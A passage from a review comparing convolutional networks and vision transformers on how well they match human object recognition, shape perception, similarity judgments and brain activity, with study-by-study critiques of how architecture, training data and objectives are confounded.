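| CLIP ViT | Transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy after smoothing removed fine texture, but only 28 percent after the 6-by-6 shuffle. If it depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it most and shuffling should have done little harm, because each shuffled piece keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. This doesn't contradict the cue-conflict results, because a network may need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

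Much of the ResNet-50's weakness came from its training. A modern training recipe raised its score on the 6-by-6 shuffle from 27.6 to 61.8 percent, less than two points below the ViT's. DeiT and Swin did better still, but they have about 87 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the ResNet-50 and 29 million for ConvNeXtV2, so their lead may be due to size. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern recipes may also have had an unfair advantage, because some cover parts of the training images, which resembles shuffling. The CLIP transformer was closest to people overall.

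People could still name about three quarters of the objects they would normally recognise after the 6-by-6 shuffle had destroyed the overall shape, which is a problem for the usual explanation. They may prefer shape when it conflicts with texture, but they don't need an intact outline to categorise an object. The photographs were probably easy, though, because the researchers had mostly chosen those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently.

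### Putting the parts together

Recognizing objects from scattered fragments tests more directly whether a network combines distant parts. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* replaced the outlines of objects with separate dots or short line segments, and varied how many each image contained. Fifty people and 1,038 models sorted the images into 12 kinds of object. For a fairer comparison, the researchers fitted a simple classifier for each condition to each model's penultimate-layer embeddings of 120 practice images.

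People answered correctly about half the time when they saw only 35 percent of the fragments. Most models did much worse and improved more slowly as fragments were added. Model accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of training images (0.81) than with computation per image (0.33).

Among models trained on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5 percent and transformers 31.2 percent, where chance was 8.3 percent. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The researchers also measured how much better each model did with line segments than with dots, since segments show the direction of the outline and should help an observer who joins them up. This benefit was 10.1 points for convolutional networks and 7.8 for transformers. The usual explanation again predicts the opposite, but the difference missed the study's threshold for significance.

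Convolutional networks can also learn this skill. The researchers trained small ResNets on ordinary photographs and fragmented versions of them. The networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and had a stronger shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, but they became slightly worse at recognising the full-colour test images.

A model can still recognise a fragmented object without using its overall shape if a few neighbouring fragments are enough to identify it. Doshi and colleagues removed this shortcut with visual anagrams, pairs of images made of the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One image might show a wolf and the other an elephant. To make a pair, they ran a diffusion model on both arrangements at once. At each step, the model estimated how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, and the researchers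 combined the two estimates.

A network passes a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed on about 1 percent of pairs. There were 72 pairs, and the published scores imply the following results:

| Network | Type | Training | Pairs passed | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Captions | 56 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer | Captions | 56 | 77.8 |
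| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Class labels | 17 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Class labels | 12 | 16.7 |
| BagNets | Convolutional, limited to small regions | Class labels | 1 to 4 | 1.4 to 5.5 |

The best networks approached human performance. Training mattered far more than architecture in these results. The SigLIP and supervised ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0 and 76.4 percent), but SigLIP passed 39 more pairs. The supervised transformer passed only five more pairs than the ResNet-50. The BagNets scored near chance, which suggests that the task can't be solved just by looking at the joins between neighbouring pieces.

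Attention to distant patches did matter in DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues restricted one layer at a time so that each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps. Restricting a middle layer this way sharply lowered the model's anagram score. The score hardly changed when they instead blocked nearby patches and left the distant ones. The supervised ViT-B/16, which has the same kind of attention, depended less on distant patches. Attention therefore lets a transformer combine distant parts, but how much it does so depends on training.

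The anagrams also show how overall shape affects distances between embeddings. In the ResNet-50, two images made of the same pieces had more similar embeddings than two images of the same animal, at every layer. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, but by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer made two images' embeddings more similar, and images of the same animal were closest. Across the networks, the anagram score correlated at 0.83 with how strongly the penultimate layer grouped images by animal.

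Shape bias did not predict these results well. Training on stylised images raised shape bias but did little to improve the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors. A network can score higher on shape bias just by relying less on texture, without getting any better at recognising shape.

Still, the study does not rule out an advantage for transformers. The caption-trained and DINOv2 networks it describes were all transformers, so it can't show whether convolutional networks with the same training would do as well. The CLIP ResNets and DINOv3 ConvNeXts would be well suited to testing this. The networks also produced their answers differently. SigLIP compared images with animal names, while DINOv2 used a classifier fitted to its embeddings.

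Shape also includes depth, which silhouettes and fragments mostly leave out. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin transformer. How much shading and internal contours help people recognize an object depends on whether the viewpoint is typical. The study treats a different pattern in networks as evidence of a different strategy.

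### Geometric figures and textures

Some evidence does favour transformers. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2025) used a test that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed for people without formal schooling. Each item has six drawings, and the task is to find the one that lacks a property the other five share, such as parallel lines. Each network's answer was the drawing whose embedding had the lowest average cosine similarity to the other five. The networks were not trained on the task.

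| Network or group | Type | Training images | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 142 million | 48.9 |
| ViT | Transformer | 14 million | 46.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 1.3 million | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1.3 million | 37.8 |
| CLIP ViT | Transformer | 400 million | 37.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 400 million | 33.3 |
| Children aged 3 to 6 | – | – | 37.7 |
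| Mundurucu adults and children | – | – | 65.3 |
| Western adults | – | – | 85.1 |

The Mundurucu are an Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling. DINOv2 and the ViT also had the most human-like pattern of difficulty across concepts. Their accuracies on the seven classes of concept, such as symmetry and Euclidean geometry, correlated above 0.90 with those of the young children. The accuracies of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, correlated well with those of the Western adults, at 0.86. With only seven classes, one unusual result could change any of these correlations considerably.

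The lead in accuracy is also small in absolute terms. Out of 45 items, the percentages correspond to 22 correct answers for DINOv2, 21 for the ViT and 17 for the ResNet-50. (The paper lists 43 concepts, but its percentages fit 45 items.) With so few items, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. One of the two transformers had trained on roughly ten times as many images as the convolutional networks, and the other on roughly a hundred times as many.

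The transformer's lead shrinks to two items when the comparison is between the two CLIP networks, which share their training. The transformer got 17 right and the ResNet 15. Both did worse than the ViT trained on class labels, even though caption training had helped in most of the comparisons with people's similarity judgments. Learning object names may not help a model with abstract drawings that differ only in an angle or a reflection.

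*Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) used simple figures to test three transformers, along with convolutional networks and people, on basic perceptual tasks involved in reading charts. It found that the transformers' agreement with people was limited.

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, July 2026) reported a clearer advantage, but for texture instead of shape. The researchers started with photographs of textures, such as braided or striped surfaces, and made three synthetic versions of each. The simplest were black-and-white pixel patterns, the next were grey textures that preserved some structure, and the most realistic kept the colours and much of the appearance of the original. Fifty-one people saw three textures at a time, all in greyscale, for 200 milliseconds. Two were of the same kind, such as original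 photographs, and people had to pick out the third, which was of another kind. They easily spotted the pixel patterns but often confused the other three kinds.

For each pair of kinds, the researchers then measured how well an image's nearest neighbours in one set predicted its counterpart's nearest neighbours in the other. The results followed people's pattern of confusion in all three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which learned to generate images) but not in VGG-19, the only convolutional network. De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture may be the main reason for the difference, because the three transformers all used attention but had different training objectives.

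Several things weaken that conclusion. Four kinds of texture make only six pairs, so each correlation with human accuracy has just six data points. The paper treats ImageNet as training data common to all four networks, but CLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger collections. VGG-19, an older network, also can't represent all convolutional networks by itself. De Paolis and colleagues expect others to resemble it, but in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 behaved very differently after its training recipe changed.

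The way they summarised the networks' features may matter even more. For the transformers, they averaged the vectors of all the patches, which discards position, but they describe no such step for VGG-19. Two samples of the same weave can have their threads in different places, so they may appear unrelated when features are compared position by position. The results for the most realistic synthetic textures hint that this happened. The algorithm that makes them matches correlations between VGG-19's own features, so each texture should be very similar to its original when those correlations are compared. Yet the neighbour measure found almost no relation between them in VGG-19. Comparing those correlations, or averaging VGG-19's features over positions, would show how much of the transformers' advantage remains.

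Even if it remains, it wouldn't support the usual explanation, which says that transformers match people better because they rely less on texture.

### Images on which models disagree

Since good models give the same answers on most ordinary photographs, harder photographs can help separate them. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used pictures from ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. In a ten-way choice, people were right 92 percent of the time after seeing a picture for 200 milliseconds. All the convolutional networks did worse, while CoCa, a model trained on images and text, and one of the two vision transformers did about as well as people. Only CoCa also showed the same order of difficulty across conditions as people. But Kul and Wills had chosen the ten categories by how well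 convolutional networks recognised them, so the gap may differ for other categories.

A more powerful approach is to make images on which two models disagree. *Controversial stimuli* pointed out in 2019 that if one model labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "race car", a person's answer must count against at least one of them. The study made its images by adjusting pixels directly. When both models were adversarially trained, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

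Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching among the images that BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. They used four adversarially trained classifiers: the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. For each pair of networks and each pair of labels A and B, they looked for an image x that minimised

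L(x) = −log f₁(A|x) − log f₂(B|x)

where f₁(A|x) is the first network's probability for A and f₂(B|x) is the second's for B. L gets close to zero only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers. The search program tried 22 candidates per round, shifted towards the better ones, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers kept 1,008 images, covering eight ImageNet classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per image. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so most images were not simply ambiguous. On the images made to separate it from another network, each network agreed with people about half the time:

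| Network | Type | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 48.6 |

The average of these four scores has to be 50 percent, because two networks give opposite answers for each image and a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. It is more informative that no network did better than the rest. If one had shared people's category boundaries, it would have scored close to the human ceiling and pulled the others below 50 percent. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people who followed one network's probabilities, and that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent.

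Agreement was no better on images all ten people labelled the same way, or when people said they were certain. A finer score, which gives more weight to confident answers, was slightly but reliably above chance for the two convolutional networks and not for the two transformers. However, the differences between the networks were not significant.

The researchers also scored each network on the images made to separate the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 percent. Each network therefore makes mistakes that the others mostly do not share, and a test on ordinary photographs, or on images aimed at other networks, can miss them. On these images, ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than either transformer did, and by the finer score both convolutional networks beat both transformers. The networks differed in size and training recipe, and the study had only one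 trained copy of each, so Reznik and colleagues do not attribute the difference to architecture.

The study also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers on all the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The mismatch between networks and people is therefore not limited to the four networks used to make the images, but it may not extend to ordinary classifiers or to models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which the study did not test.

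The researchers searched for extreme cases and kept the most extreme ones, so the scores also don't measure how often these networks would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. Like Hu and colleagues' experiment with hybrid animals, this one compared labels, not distances between embeddings, so it does not test how well the embeddings predict similarity judgments.

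## Separating architecture from training data and objective

Many of the convolutional networks in these comparisons are older designs trained on about a million labelled photographs. Transformers came later, and many were trained on hundreds of millions of images, often with captions or without any labels. If a study compares the average transformer with the average convolutional network, the difference reflects all these changes, not just architecture.

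The four models in this table are invented, and so are their scores.

| Invented model | Architecture | Training images | Objective | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Convolutional | 1 million | Class labels | 0.40 |
| B | Convolutional | 400 million | Captions | 0.60 |
| C | Transformer | 400 million | Captions | 0.60 |
| D | Transformer | 2 billion | Captions | 0.70 |

Model B, a convolutional network, and model C, a transformer, had the same training and score the same, so architecture makes no difference here, even though the transformers average 0.65 and the convolutional networks 0.50. Without B, the two transformers would lead A by 0.25 on average, and it would be unclear how much of that lead, if any, came from attention. The difference between A and B could come from the extra images or from the captions.

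Researchers have dealt with this problem either by collecting many public networks and estimating each factor's contribution statistically, or by training networks that differ in as few ways as possible.

### Geometric shapes and the size of the training set

In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) used the statistical approach. They tested ResNets, ConvNeXts, vision transformers and CORnet, a convolutional network modelled on the brain's visual system. The networks had 20 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 2 billion images.

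In the first task, 330 people looked at nine quadrilaterals at a time and clicked on the one with a different shape. The other eight differed only in size and rotation. For each pair of shapes, the researchers divided people's success rate by their average response time, so a pair counted as very dissimilar if people told the shapes apart quickly and reliably. For each network, they measured a pair's dissimilarity as the average distance between 36 versions of one shape and 36 versions of the other.

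The best networks' dissimilarities correlated with people's at almost 0.9, against a noise ceiling of 0.99. A symbolic model, which counts the differences between two shapes in properties such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68. All the networks trained on 2 billion captioned images beat the symbolic model, while those trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes did worse.

In the second task, 125 people memorised a line drawing and then picked it out from six. There were 68 drawings, each generated by a short computer program. The researchers predicted how long people would take to choose from the distances d between the target's embedding and those of the five distractors:

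difficulty = Σ 1 / d(target, distractor), summed over the five distractors

A distractor that closely resembles the target adds a lot to this sum, and a very different one adds almost nothing. After the researchers removed the effect of image brightness, the best network's predictions correlated at 0.54 with people's choice times. Adding the length of the shortest program that could draw the target raised the correlation to 0.71, still below the ceiling of 0.90. The network's distances therefore lacked something that made complex shapes hard for people.

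In the third task, the networks had to match photographs of 24 things, such as a giraffe or a key, with cartoons made of lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. For each photograph, the researchers ranked all the cartoons by their distance from it and noted the rank of the correct one. They did the same for realistic line drawings. Random guessing would give an average rank of 12.5, and the best network reached 2.2. The researchers assigned people a rank of 1, because people in an earlier experiment had named each of the chosen pictures correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

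#### Shuffling one factor at a time

For each task, Pajot and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a network's score from four factors: training-set size, number of parameters, training method, and architecture (transformer or convolutional). They then shuffled the values of one factor among the networks and measured the drop in R², the share of variance explained. A large drop means the predictions depended heavily on that factor.

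For the quadrilaterals, shuffling training-set size lowered R² by 0.84, and shuffling architecture lowered it by 0.23. Shuffling training method or number of parameters made almost no difference. For the memory task, R² fell by 1.55 for training-set size and 0.17 for architecture.

R² can fall by more than 1 because it becomes negative when predictions are worse than guessing the average. Shuffling a factor removes its contribution and also adds random errors of the same size. If the factors were unrelated, the fall would therefore be about twice the share of variance that the factor explains. On that assumption, training-set size would explain about 42 percent of the differences between networks on the quadrilaterals, and architecture about 12 percent. The factors are related, so these percentages are only rough.

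The effect of architecture also depended on including the older convolutional networks. When Pajot and colleagues compared the transformers only with ConvNeXts, the effect was no longer statistically significant for the quadrilaterals (p = 0.17) or for the memory task. This suggests that much of the apparent transformer advantage came from comparing new transformers with old convolutional networks. Architecture may still have an effect, because a real difference is harder to detect with fewer networks.

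In the third task, by contrast, training method mattered most, with a fall of 0.78, compared with 0.14 for training-set size. Networks trained with DINO methods matched the pictures best, followed by CLIP models and then classifiers.

#### How far the regression can be trusted

In the first two tasks, the researchers fitted the regression to scores based on 80 percent of the participants and tested it on scores based on the rest. Both sets of scores covered the same networks, so the test shows that the result holds for other people, but not that it holds for other networks. A second analysis, which treated each network as a separate observation, also found that agreement increased with training-set size. But networks from the same family share much of their training, so they are not fully independent evidence.

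The networks were trained on only six datasets, and the classifiers were mostly trained on the smallest ones. The effect of dataset size may therefore be partly due to the training objective or to more varied images. Pajot and colleagues add that a larger dataset is more likely to contain diagrams and other geometric figures, perhaps including some very similar to those in the tests.

They also scored each network by its best layer, which favoured the transformers because they had more layers to choose from. But using only the last layer would have disadvantaged caption-trained transformers, because their middle layers matched people best.

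### Networks trained alike

Training different architectures on the same images avoids many of these problems. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on 64 million video frames from head-mounted cameras. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so the researchers cropped each frame around the point where the camera wearer was looking. They had eye-tracking data for only 45 of about 3,600 hours of video and used a model to predict gaze for the rest. Both networks learned contrastively to produce similar embeddings for crops taken within a few seconds of each other and dissimilar embeddings for other crops.

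The researchers then fitted simple classifiers to the embeddings and later repeated the experiment with a ConvNeXt-B. The table shows the average accuracy for each kind of test.

| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt-B (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories | 46.9 | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| Fine distinctions, such as car models | 38.4 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| Individual objects | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
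| Scenes | 43.0 | 41.3 | 39.8 |

The transformer did best in all three tests of object recognition and worst on scenes. Its largest lead over the ResNet-50 was 13 points, on fine distinctions. On the same test, it led the ConvNeXt-B, which is about the same size as the transformer, by less than 6 points.

The transformer's embeddings also better reflected which objects tend to appear together, such as a knife and an oven. The researchers compared the networks' embeddings of THINGS photographs with vectors based on how often objects occur in the same picture, using centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares two sets of similarities. The ViT scored about 0.48 and the ResNet-50 about 0.33. Training on full frames, without pairing images taken at different moments, lowered these scores by only 0.03 and 0.01. In this experiment, the choice of architecture mattered more than these changes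 in training.

These results favour transformers, but the study did not compare the networks with human judgments. Recognition accuracy predicts human similarity judgments poorly, and people can find a knife and an oven dissimilar even though both belong in a kitchen. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), and the main results used pairs of crops up to three seconds apart for the ResNet-50 but only one second for the ViT.

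#### One network with two objectives

Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, kept the architecture the same and changed the objective. They used a recurrent convolutional network, which has sideways and feedback connections. They trained one version to name the categories in a photograph and another to produce a language model's embedding of the photograph's caption. They trained ten copies of each version on the same photographs, with matching random starting weights.

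63 people arranged 100 photographs of scenes on a screen by similarity and, in a separate session, did the same with 100 sentences describing those scenes. The average dissimilarities from the two tasks correlated at 0.78, so a short sentence evidently contains much of the information people use to compare scenes.

From the fourth layer on, the caption-trained version matched both sets of human judgments significantly better than the label-trained one. It also did better than AlexNet and DINOv2. A convolutional network trained with the right objective can therefore match human judgments better than a modern transformer, although the comparison with DINOv2 did not control for training.

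The choice of photographs may have helped the caption-trained network. The 100 scenes came from a set selected to cover a wide range of caption embeddings, so they differed in ways that captions describe well. Captions also mention actions and relations that a list of categories leaves out. The experiment shows that the objective matters, but it can't separate the effect of predicting an embedding from the effect of this extra information.

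### Which parts belong to one object

People have to see which parts of a photograph belong together before they can judge what kind of object it shows. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object or on different ones. The experiment used 255 photographs with four pairs of dots each, or 1,020 trials. The students were right 90 percent of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on the same object, and fastest when those dots were also close together.

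For each of nine networks, the researchers trained a small additional network to answer the same question from the features at the two dots. Each small network learned from about 30,000 trials with other photographs.

| Training | ViT-B correct (%) | ConvNeXt-B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K labels | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K labels | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| DINO, on ImageNet without labels | 76.5 | – |
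| MAE (filling in hidden patches), on ImageNet | 80.7 | – |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | – |
| DINOv3 | 91.9 | 86.7 |

Training made the largest difference. The DINOv3 version of each architecture did almost 20 points better than the version trained on ImageNet-21K labels. The transformer also beat the convolutional network in all three matched pairs, by 10.6, 4.8 and 5.2 points. On ImageNet alone, replacing labels with DINO or MAE improved the transformer by 6 to 10 points, about as much as the difference between the two architectures. Much of DINOv3's larger gain may therefore come from its far larger training set.

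The researchers then trained similar networks to predict people's reaction times. The nine models ranked in largely the same order, with the DINOv3 transformer first. Adeli and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than architecture, but they acknowledge that their models don't fully separate the two. The DINOv3 ConvNeXt learned from a transformer teacher, so its high score shows that a convolutional network can represent objects this way, but not that it would learn to do so without such a teacher.

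### Where people look

A more balanced design gave convolutional networks the advantage. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) built four systems that write captions for photographs. Each system had an encoder to process the image, either a ResNet-101 or a ViT-B/16, and a decoder to write the text, either a transformer or an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads and writes one word at a time). They trained all four systems on the same captions with the same settings.

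As it generates text, the decoder weights some parts of the image more than others. The researchers compared these weights with the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some people described the whole scene, and others said what somebody in the picture was paying attention to. The table gives each system's agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between two people.

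| Encoder | Decoder | Describing the scene (%) | Describing someone's attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | LSTM | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LSTM | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Transformer | 60.3 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 46.8 | 56.6 |

The convolutional encoder did better in every matched comparison, by 6 to 17 points. The choice of decoder explained more of the variance in agreement than the choice of encoder did (43 percent versus 9 percent).

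The high scores of the LSTM systems are partly misleading. The systems spread their weight almost evenly over 195 of the 196 parts of the image, while people's gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 parts. The score depends only on the order of the weights, so even a nearly uniform map can score well. When the task was to describe scenes, the best system did no better than a hand-designed model that predicts which parts of a picture stand out.

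The encoders were also not fully matched, because each was pretrained separately on ImageNet. The study measured how decoders weight parts of an image, not distances between image embeddings. It is evidence against a general advantage for transformers, but it doesn't show which architecture better predicts similarity or category judgments.

### Brain recordings as indirect evidence

Researchers also test whether a network's features predict people's brain activity as they look at pictures. These tests give only indirect evidence about human judgments, because a network could predict activity in the brain's visual areas well and still fail to match people's judgments of which objects are similar.

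*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* compared six convolutional networks and two transformers as predictors of ten people's EEG. When features from all layers were combined, the correlations ranged from 0.640 for a CLIP transformer to 0.677 for AlexNet. The strongest match came about 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, when the brain's response mainly reflects simple features such as edges, which may explain why a network as old as AlexNet did well. Transformers matched the later part of the response better, especially in their deeper layers.

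*Only Brains Align with Brains* tested how well 47 models predicted fMRI recordings of brain activity in people watching short videos. CLIP's ResNet-50 and its vision transformer were both among the best predictors. In most brain regions, several models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, so the ranking provides little evidence about the effect of architecture. The study then tested whether a model that matched one region also had the right pattern of matches to other regions. Even top-ranked models often failed this stricter test.

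*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* also describes a large 2024 fMRI comparison by Conwell and colleagues. When training was matched, convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in object-related parts of the brain about equally well, and the objective and training images had a larger effect than the architecture. Christian and colleagues instead found an advantage for convolutional encoders when they used their systems' attention weights to predict fMRI responses, so neither result supports a general advantage for transformers.

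### Possible reasons for a transformer advantage

Researchers have suggested several reasons besides reliance on shape why transformers might match people better. Some experiments test these by changing the supposed cause directly.

#### Attention across the whole image

Like Qiu and colleagues, Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that their transformer had an advantage because it could attend across the whole image. In their study, the transformer better captured which objects appear together. They found that its middle layers already captured this information well, while the ResNet-50 reached a comparable level only in its deeper layers. This fits the explanation, but they didn't limit the reach of attention to see whether the advantage disappeared.

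Doshi and colleagues did limit it, and found that DINOv2 depended on distant patches more than a transformer trained on class labels did. Similarly, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not when the same architecture was trained to classify images.

The DINOv3 ConvNeXt grouped parts into objects well without attention, so attention isn't essential for that task. For similarity judgments, a direct test would be to restrict attention in a CLIP transformer to neighbouring patches, retrain the model, and check whether it predicted fewer of people's odd-one-out choices.

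#### Keeping the patches separate

Transformers keep a separate vector for each patch up to the last layer, so they may preserve details that pooling would average away. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, the CLIP transformer's correlation with EEG was 0.476 with only the class token and 0.640 with every patch kept separate, compared with 0.659 for the CLIP ResNet-50. Most of the convolutional network's lead therefore came from comparing its full feature maps with a summary of the transformer's patches.

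This doesn't show that patches give transformers an advantage, because convolutional feature maps also keep different parts of the image separate. What may matter more is how the features of different patches relate to each other. Adeli and colleagues tested this with the Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image:

G(i,j) = cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the vector for patch i. In a network that represents objects well, similarity is high between two patches of the same cat and low between a patch of the cat and a patch of the sofa. Networks whose similarities better separated an object from its surroundings also tended to predict people's reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks.

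The researchers then continued training two ViTs and two ConvNeXts on ImageNet labels while making their Gram matrices more like that of the DINOv3 transformer. All four became better at grouping, by about 8 to 18 points, and at predicting people's reaction times. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks because the researchers changed the patch similarities directly. The ViTs improved more than the ConvNeXts, perhaps because attention already compares pairs of patches.

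The experiment tested grouping within a photograph, not similarity between photographs. Most of the studies of similarity and typicality used one pooled embedding per image, so the structure of the patches could affect their results only through that embedding.

#### Compression towards class labels

In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, the deeper layers of convolutional networks predicted EEG less well, even in networks that weren't trained to classify images. MoCo, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, showed this decline, and its overall score was almost the same as the supervised ResNet-50's (0.673 and 0.670). The CLIP ResNet-50, which learned from captions, showed it too. These results cast doubt on the paper's suggested explanation, which is that a network trained to sort images into 1,000 classes can discard anything that doesn't help it tell the classes apart.

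Simkova and colleagues provide better support for the idea, since changing the objective from labels to caption embeddings improved the match with human similarity judgments. But a simple account of lost information doesn't fit other results. Networks trained on only 2 to 64 broad classes matched people's odd-one-out choices better than ordinary classifiers did, even though their training task required less detail, so the kind of information a network discards may matter more than the amount.

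Compression could still give transformers a misleading advantage when a study compares a convolutional classifier with a transformer trained on captions. It is less likely to explain an advantage when both networks are classifiers, because classification training then encourages both to discard information.

#### Better use of large training sets

Transformers might also benefit more from additional images than convolutional networks do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this for classification, where transformers overtook ResNets only when the training set was very large. Pajot and colleagues suggest that, for human alignment too, many older convolutional networks gain less from huge datasets than newer designs do.

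If this is a general difference between the architectures, transformers should improve more than modern convolutional networks as the training set grows. The results of Adeli and colleagues show the opposite over one small range of training set sizes. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training data improved object grouping by 7.4 points in the ConvNeXt but by only 1.6 in the ViT. This comparison covers a single pair of networks, and the ConvNeXt had more room to improve.

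Pajot and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of more data depended on the training method. Testing whether it depends on architecture would require the same analysis, preferably with ConvNeXts and transformers trained on several sizes of the same dataset.

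## Embeddings retrained on human judgments

A fitted linear map can make an embedding match people's judgments only if the embedding already contains the information people use. Researchers have to retrain the network itself when some of that information is missing or is in a form that a linear map can't extract.

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, used VGG-16 to predict which of two bird photographs people found more similar to a third. Unmodified embeddings predicted 67.8 percent of choices correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving each feature one weight, as Peterson and colleagues did, raised accuracy to 78.0 percent, and using an unrestricted matrix instead raised it to 90.3 percent. Much of the information needed to predict the choices was therefore already in this convolutional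 network. However, the test photographs had also appeared in the fitting data, and accuracy was lower on new photographs.

### A map that preserves near neighbours

A map that fits human judgments well can make an embedding worse for other purposes. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted maps to the THINGS triplets. Most of these triplets combine unrelated objects, so people's answers depend mainly on broad categories such as animals or food. A map fitted only to those answers can discard all other information. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, such a map reduced the cosine distance between an otter and a warthog from 0.305 to 0.006, making them almost indistinguishable. Only 12.2 percent of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour.

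To prevent this, the researchers developed the gLocal transform, which chooses the matrix W that minimises

(1 − α) L(global) + α L(local) + λ ‖W − mI‖²

L(global) is the error in predicting people's odd-one-out choices. To compute L(local), the researchers turn each ImageNet photograph's similarities to all the others into probabilities, so that near neighbours get most of the weight. L(local) is large if the map changes these probabilities. The last term keeps W close to mI, which rescales the embedding without changing any cosine similarity. The constants α and λ set the balance between the terms.

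With the gLocal transform, 76.3 percent of photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Without L(local), 73.7 percent did, so most of the nearest neighbours were preserved by keeping the map close to the original embedding.

The table shows results for two CLIP models trained on the same captioned images. Anomaly detection means spotting images that do not belong to a given class. A score of 50 is chance level.

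| Network | Map | Human odd-one-out choices (%) | Classification from five examples (%) | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 52.78 | 53.05 | 89.65 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Plain fit | 59.92 | 41.20 | 90.75 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | gLocal | 59.89 | 55.01 | 91.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 46.71 | 67.71 | 90.16 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Plain fit | 60.13 | 47.62 | 92.79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | gLocal | 60.05 | 69.91 | 95.19 |

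The plain fit lowered classification accuracy by 12 points in the ResNet and 20 in the transformer. The gLocal transform avoided this loss, and its agreement with people was less than 0.1 points below the plain fit's. As in the 2022 comparison, the two networks matched people almost equally well with a fitted map, so the ResNet's initial 6-point lead came mostly from how the networks weighted information.

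Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried the transform on four ImageNet classifiers, where it usually made anomaly detection worse. For example, a ResNet-50's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7 to 89.7. They suggest that these classifiers' embeddings may not capture the concepts that organise human judgments. All four classifiers were convolutional, but training is a more likely explanation than architecture, because the CLIP ResNet-50 is also mostly convolutional and it improved.

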